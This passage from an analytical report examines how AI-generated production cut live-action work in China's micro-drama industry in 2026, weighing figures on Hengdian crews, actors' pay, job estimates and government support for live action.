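The method eliminated on-camera acting, along with the makeup, costume fitting and stunt work that a cast needs. Ren Xu told Zhang and Bai that AI had also sharply reduced the demand for set construction, lighting and camera operation. Writing, design, voice acting and editing remained, though the designers' drawings now go to an AI model instead of a workshop.

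Ren named AI directors and "AIGC coordinators" as the new roles. Liang Zikang of 创壹科技 told China Newsweek that the company had replaced the usual film departments with four groups that handle creative planning, generation, digital asset management and compliance review. Liang expects repetitive jobs to shrink and jobs in creative control and review to become more valuable. Pay already follows a similar pattern. Beginners earn about as much as ordinary post-production staff, while people who know both film and AI earn far more. Li thinks the work will divide further, until some people write only one kind of instruction.

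China Newsweek also reports that demand for AI editors in mid-2026 was 179% higher than a year earlier. Without the number of vacancies, it is unclear whether that means thousands of new jobs or a few dozen.

### Did 100 people do the work of 2,000?

A medium-sized television drama has a crew of 140 to 150, according to China Newsweek, or more than 200, according to 张 and colleagues. The AI crew therefore had about half to two thirds as many people as usual.

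The AI crew also worked for less time. A hundred people working for eight to nine months put in 800 to 900 person-months. A conventional crew of 150 to 200 working for one to two years would put in 1,800 to 4,800, or two to six times as many. This comparison overstates the difference, because hardly anyone on a conventional drama works from the first day to the last.

These crew sizes leave out actors, extras and effects companies, and a drama with a war in heaven needs many of all three. A list of everyone who worked on such a drama for even one day might reach 2,000 names. But Li's hundred people worked for months, and 2,000 people working that long at the same average pay would cost over 400 million yuan. Cost comparisons by Mango TV's managers imply a total of only 216 to 270 million yuan for a top-tier costume drama. Li's ratio of 20 to one therefore greatly overstates the labor saved.

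### Emptier sets at Hengdian

Hengdian, in Zhejiang province, is China's largest film and television base, and many actors live there between jobs. Its streets of imitation palaces made it the main place to shoot costume micro-dramas. It also has the most figures on how live-action work changed in 2026. The last row of the table covers releases on Douyin.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Reported by |
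|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-drama crews shooting per week, October | Nearly 60 | About 20 | Caixin's *显影｜横店人聚散* (2026) |
| Crews shooting per week, first half | About 30 | 22.75 | 浙江日报's *读懂横店的转身* (2026) |
| Micro-drama shoots started, first quarter | Not given | Down three quarters | 浙江日报 |
| Micro-drama crews received | 4,016 in all of 2025 | 1,499 by the end of May | 第一财经's *AI冲击下的横店* (2026) |
| New live-action micro-dramas on Douyin | 5,161 in February 2026 | Over 1,000 in June | 第一财经, from DataEye |

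The October figures, which show a fall of about two thirds, are the best of these because they compare the same month in two years and come from the studios' own data. A director at Hengdian independently gave 第一财经 an estimate of 60% to 70%.

The count of 1,499 crews to the end of May is more doubtful. 第一财经 describes it as a fall of at least half from a year earlier, but five months at the average rate for 2025 would have brought about 1,670 crews, only a tenth more. For the fall to be half, Hengdian would have had to receive three quarters of its 2025 crews by the end of May 2025. Yet 张 and colleagues report that it opened many sets to micro-dramas only that June. The weekly average of 22.75 crews can't include all micro-dramas, since 1,499 crews in five months is about 70 a week. It may count mainly long productions.

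Releases lag behind shooting, so the work dried up before the release figures showed it. Liu Zun, head of DataEye's research institute, told 第一财经 that some live-action titles released in April and May had been in stock. Given DataEye's count, the industry association was very unlikely to have been counting titles when it put live action's share of the second-quarter market at nearly 40%.

### AI and the earlier slump

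The market for long dramas was shrinking before AI could make them. 张 and colleagues found that film workers were already moving into micro-dramas in 2025 because of this. In the third quarter of 2026, 49% fewer new long dramas came out than a year earlier, evidently without AI replacing the casts, since hardly any of the new dramas were AI-made.

Live-action micro-dramas had become too expensive. In late 2023 a lead actor earned 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day, according to 新民周刊 (2026), and by 2025 one producer was paying 70,000. In *郑州与横店之间* (2026), a partner in a Zhengzhou company told 嗅态 that a drama's cost had risen from about 200,000 yuan to between 1.2 and 1.5 million.

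The platforms then paid less. According to 新民周刊, news spread in early March 2026 that Hongguo had suspended live-action projects in bulk and ended its guaranteed payments. A vice-president of its parent group replied that it was adjusting the payments and would invest more in live action. 嗅态 writes that earnings for a drama that reached 50 million on Hongguo's popularity index fell from between 1 and 1.5 million yuan to between 400,000 and 600,000. At the new rate, a producer who had spent 1.2 million yuan on such a drama would lose at least half of it.

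ByteDance had released Seedance 2.0 only weeks earlier, so the effects of AI and of the lower payments can't be separated by timing. The two causes may also be linked. A platform with many cheap AI dramas has less reason to guarantee money for expensive ones, and ByteDance owns both Hongguo and Seedance.

The strongest evidence that AI removes jobs comes from cases where a company replaced a planned shoot. The actor Xu Peng had two micro-dramas lined up for the spring, but the company dropped most of its live-action projects and turned several of the scripts into AI productions, 新民周刊 reports. Wang Benzhi had accepted a job as a production manager, but the company kept postponing the start date, then said it was moving entirely to AI and no longer needed the post, according to *China’s Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* (Ma, 2026).

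Such accounts show that AI replaced some live-action work, but not how much. AI probably explains a large part of the collapse in micro-dramas after the Spring Festival, when the boom ended within weeks. It explains much less of the general shortage of work. In *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026), the actor Yin Jiaxuan takes a similar view and also blames falling investment and the platforms' policies.

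### Lower rates and fewer days

By July, leading actors' pay had fallen by more than 50% and mid-tier actors' pay by more than 80% on average, while extras at the bottom earned less than 100 yuan a day. *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* (Chen, 2026) cites these figures from state television. The change for extras is smaller than it may seem, because 张 and colleagues had put their pay at 80 to 150 yuan a day in 2025.

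The 80% figure probably describes monthly income rather than day rates. 嗅态 reports that some actors' rates fell from 1,500 yuan a day to 800, and that they worked only four or five days a month between March and May. An actor who had worked 12 days a month before would have lost about 80% of their income.

Nearly all individual accounts describe both lower rates and less work. Wang Yulu, who mostly plays maids, told 浙江日报 that a part with three lines had paid 400 yuan in 2025 and now paid 150 to 200. She said she used to get two or three parts a month and now waited two months for one. The director Jiang Yichen told 第一财经 that his day rate had dropped from 5,000 or 6,000 yuan to 2,000 or 3,000. All these comparisons start from 2025, the best year yet for micro-drama workers, so the fall looks steeper than it would if measured from 2023.

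Many actors have taken other work. Xu Peng sells vegetables at country markets, as he used to do between shoots, and has turned down a few micro-dramas that looked too cheap. Luo Xinyuan plays a martial arts heroine for visitors at Hengdian, nearly 13 hours a day in high season. She told Chen that the work was tiring but she worried less about the next job.

Hengdian also sells tourists the chance to star in their own micro-drama, with a professional director, for 388 yuan. On the busiest day of the October holiday it had 70 to 80 orders, according to 第一财经, or at most about 31,000 yuan in sales. A cheap costume micro-drama described in 远灼's *从横店狂飙到好莱坞* (2026) cost 40,000 yuan a day over a five-day shoot, so tourist shoots brought in less on their busiest day than one small crew used to spend in a day.

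### What "690,000 jobs" means

张 and colleagues estimated that micro-dramas directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025: 450,000 in production crews, 32,000 main actors and 207,000 extras. They modeled this number from interviews and stated assumptions because China has no official count.

They also estimated the amount of work at 36.85 million days, or only about 53 days per person. At 250 working days a year, that equals roughly 147,000 full-time jobs. Ma cites the industry association's figure of 219,000 people directly employed in 2024. The number of people employed can hardly have tripled in a year when the market doubled, so the two studies probably define a job differently.

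Over the years, 150,000 extras have registered with Hengdian's actors' guild, but 张 and colleagues put the number of active performers there at about 8,000.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026, so it is impossible to say how many of the 690,000 have lost work. A live-action crew of 60 to 90 people shooting for five to ten days puts in 300 to 900 days of work, before editing. *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China's microdrama scene* reports one company's estimate that five people could make an AI micro-drama of ordinary quality in about a week, which is 25 to 35 days of work. By this rough comparison, AI removes around nine tenths of the labor per title, or more.

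But there are many more AI titles, with roughly 387,000 released between January and August. At 25 to 35 days each, they would have taken 10 to 14 million days, compared with about 25 million in an average eight months of 2025. The estimate for AI titles is probably too high, because many are short or made by one person. Still, AI micro-dramas may provide a lot of work, though mostly for different people.

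### Who gets the new work

嗅态 reports that editors find it easier to switch to AI production than camera and lighting crews do, some of whom tried it and gave up because they were too slow. Liu Zun told 第一财经 that 90% of people in micro-dramas had switched to AI productions. That can't be true of the whole workforce of 690,000, since more than a third were actors and extras, and AI dramas don't need most of them. The figure may be closer to the truth for production companies.

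Some workers have successfully moved into AI production. Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026) describes former animators, cinematographers and effects artists helping to build the studio's production system. A director who goes by Qiu Qiu moved from live action to AI, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Tangermann writes that the micro-drama director Wang Yushun also uses AI extensively but had to lay off staff, so one person can retrain while others at the same company lose their jobs.

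The new jobs are insecure too. Tan Chen, a 21-year-old student who runs an AI production company in Jinan, told McCarthy and Jiang that clients used to pay 1,000 yuan a minute but now offered as little as 150. China Newsweek reported that an AI producer called Dapeng cut his team, most of whom came from outside film, from 30 people to eight in 2026. He mainly blamed tighter regulation of micro-dramas.

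### Synthetic performers and the actors' answers

Chinese television used synthetic performers before models could generate a whole episode. Lili Ziren, who played Er Zhuang in the 2023 series *I Am Nobody*, was the first AI actor in China to appear alongside a human cast, according to New Lines Magazine's *China's First AI Actor Makes Her Debut*. Her makers needed only a week, but unlike Sun Xiaosheng, she required human stand-ins, whose footage was then changed in post-production.

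Some viewers liked that Lili, an AI performer, could never cause a scandal. Others refused to believe she wasn't human, and one asked why an AI would have wrinkles on its forehead. She played one role alongside many human actors, so her effect on employment was tiny. The concern now is that AI can replace whole casts. Synthetic performers are also moving from micro-dramas into advertising because they cost less than actors and give producers more control, according to China Daily's *Job concerns rise as AI-generated actors take roles* (2026).

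Li Xiaolong, an acting student in Shanghai, told China Daily that AI performers might be good enough for viewers who mainly follow the plot, but that some would still want the nuance of human acting. Yin told Jiang that he would consider licensing his likeness. The actor Yu Shutian, who believes an AI character has her face, has begun directing with AI herself. Junlin, a 24-year-old actor who had worked only seven days in June, told McCarthy and Jiang that AI could never replace a real person but might be able to replace her.

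Junlin's distinction matters because the losses are unequal. Famous actors can sell their likenesses and attract an audience by name. Beginners used to learn by playing small parts in cheap productions, many of which AI has replaced. If those parts don't come back, future leading actors will have fewer places to learn.

### Li's forecast and Ren's slogan

Li told Tencent Technology that 99% of film and television would use AI within three years. The figure in China Newsweek was 90%. Either is plausible because Li counts any use of AI. Zhang and Bai list noise reduction, color correction and rough editing among its uses in ordinary dramas, so the forecast could come true without any actors losing parts.

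Li predicts that live action will survive only as a rare artistic choice, like stage plays. So far there is little evidence for this. The producer Ma Haijun told Zhejiang Daily that he uses AI to plan shots and create large effects, but leaves the main scenes to actors. Another company still makes ten live-action micro-dramas a month and plans to make more.

Li also argues that AI did not cause the crisis, because live action had become too expensive for the platforms to buy. He is right about the costs. He expects only short-term pain for people in narrow trades, such as a crew member whose only job is hammering nails. But new jobs for prompt writers won't help that person unless someone pays for retraining. Mango TV trains its own staff in AI, but that doesn't help freelancers at Hengdian.

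Ren's phrase "Humans lead. AI executes" is a fair description of how the crew worked, but it only covers who makes the decisions. A production can keep humans in charge while employing far fewer of them, because most people's job used to be carrying out those decisions.

### Money and dedicated sections for live action

At its September briefing, the NRTA called live-action dramas the mainstay of quality production. It promised to guide platforms to create dedicated sections for them and to provide financial support, Xinhua reported. On 5 November an official repeated the promise and added support through recommendation algorithms and awards, according to Xinhua's *广电总局重申：扶持真人微短剧 规范AI微短剧* (2026). Neither report gives an amount. The promise covers only micro-dramas, so it does not help actors who might have had parts in a live-action *Post Journey to the West*.

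Hongguo pays for live action, but it started doing so before the NRTA's promise. Its fund dates from late 2024, covers 30% to 100% of a chosen project's budget and has supported nearly 150 micro-dramas, according to 新华财经 (2026). That is a small number compared with the 4,016 crews that came to Hengdian in 2025 alone. Since the second half of 2026, the fund has also backed nearly 20 AI dramas. 新民周刊 reports that another Hongguo program brought back some live-action work in June, three months before the NRTA's promise.

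Hengdian has stopped charging rent for more than 130 soundstages and opened over 200,000 square meters of modern sets free of charge. It estimates that the full package cuts a crew's costs by about 30%. 浙江日报 names three productions due to arrive from November, including a new season of the costume mystery *唐朝诡事录*, though they may have planned to come anyway. Hengdian is also building an AI platform with ByteDance's cloud business, and the assets it plans to offer include digital extras.

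There is no sign yet that the NRTA's promise of funding has brought work back. A micro-drama takes only days to shoot, so new money could have increased the number of crews by October, but Hengdian still had only about 20 a week. In early November Caixin put the AI share of the year's releases at over 94%. Two months is a short time for a funding program, though. Without published amounts or a list of funded projects, even a recovery in 2027 would be hard to attribute to the NRTA.
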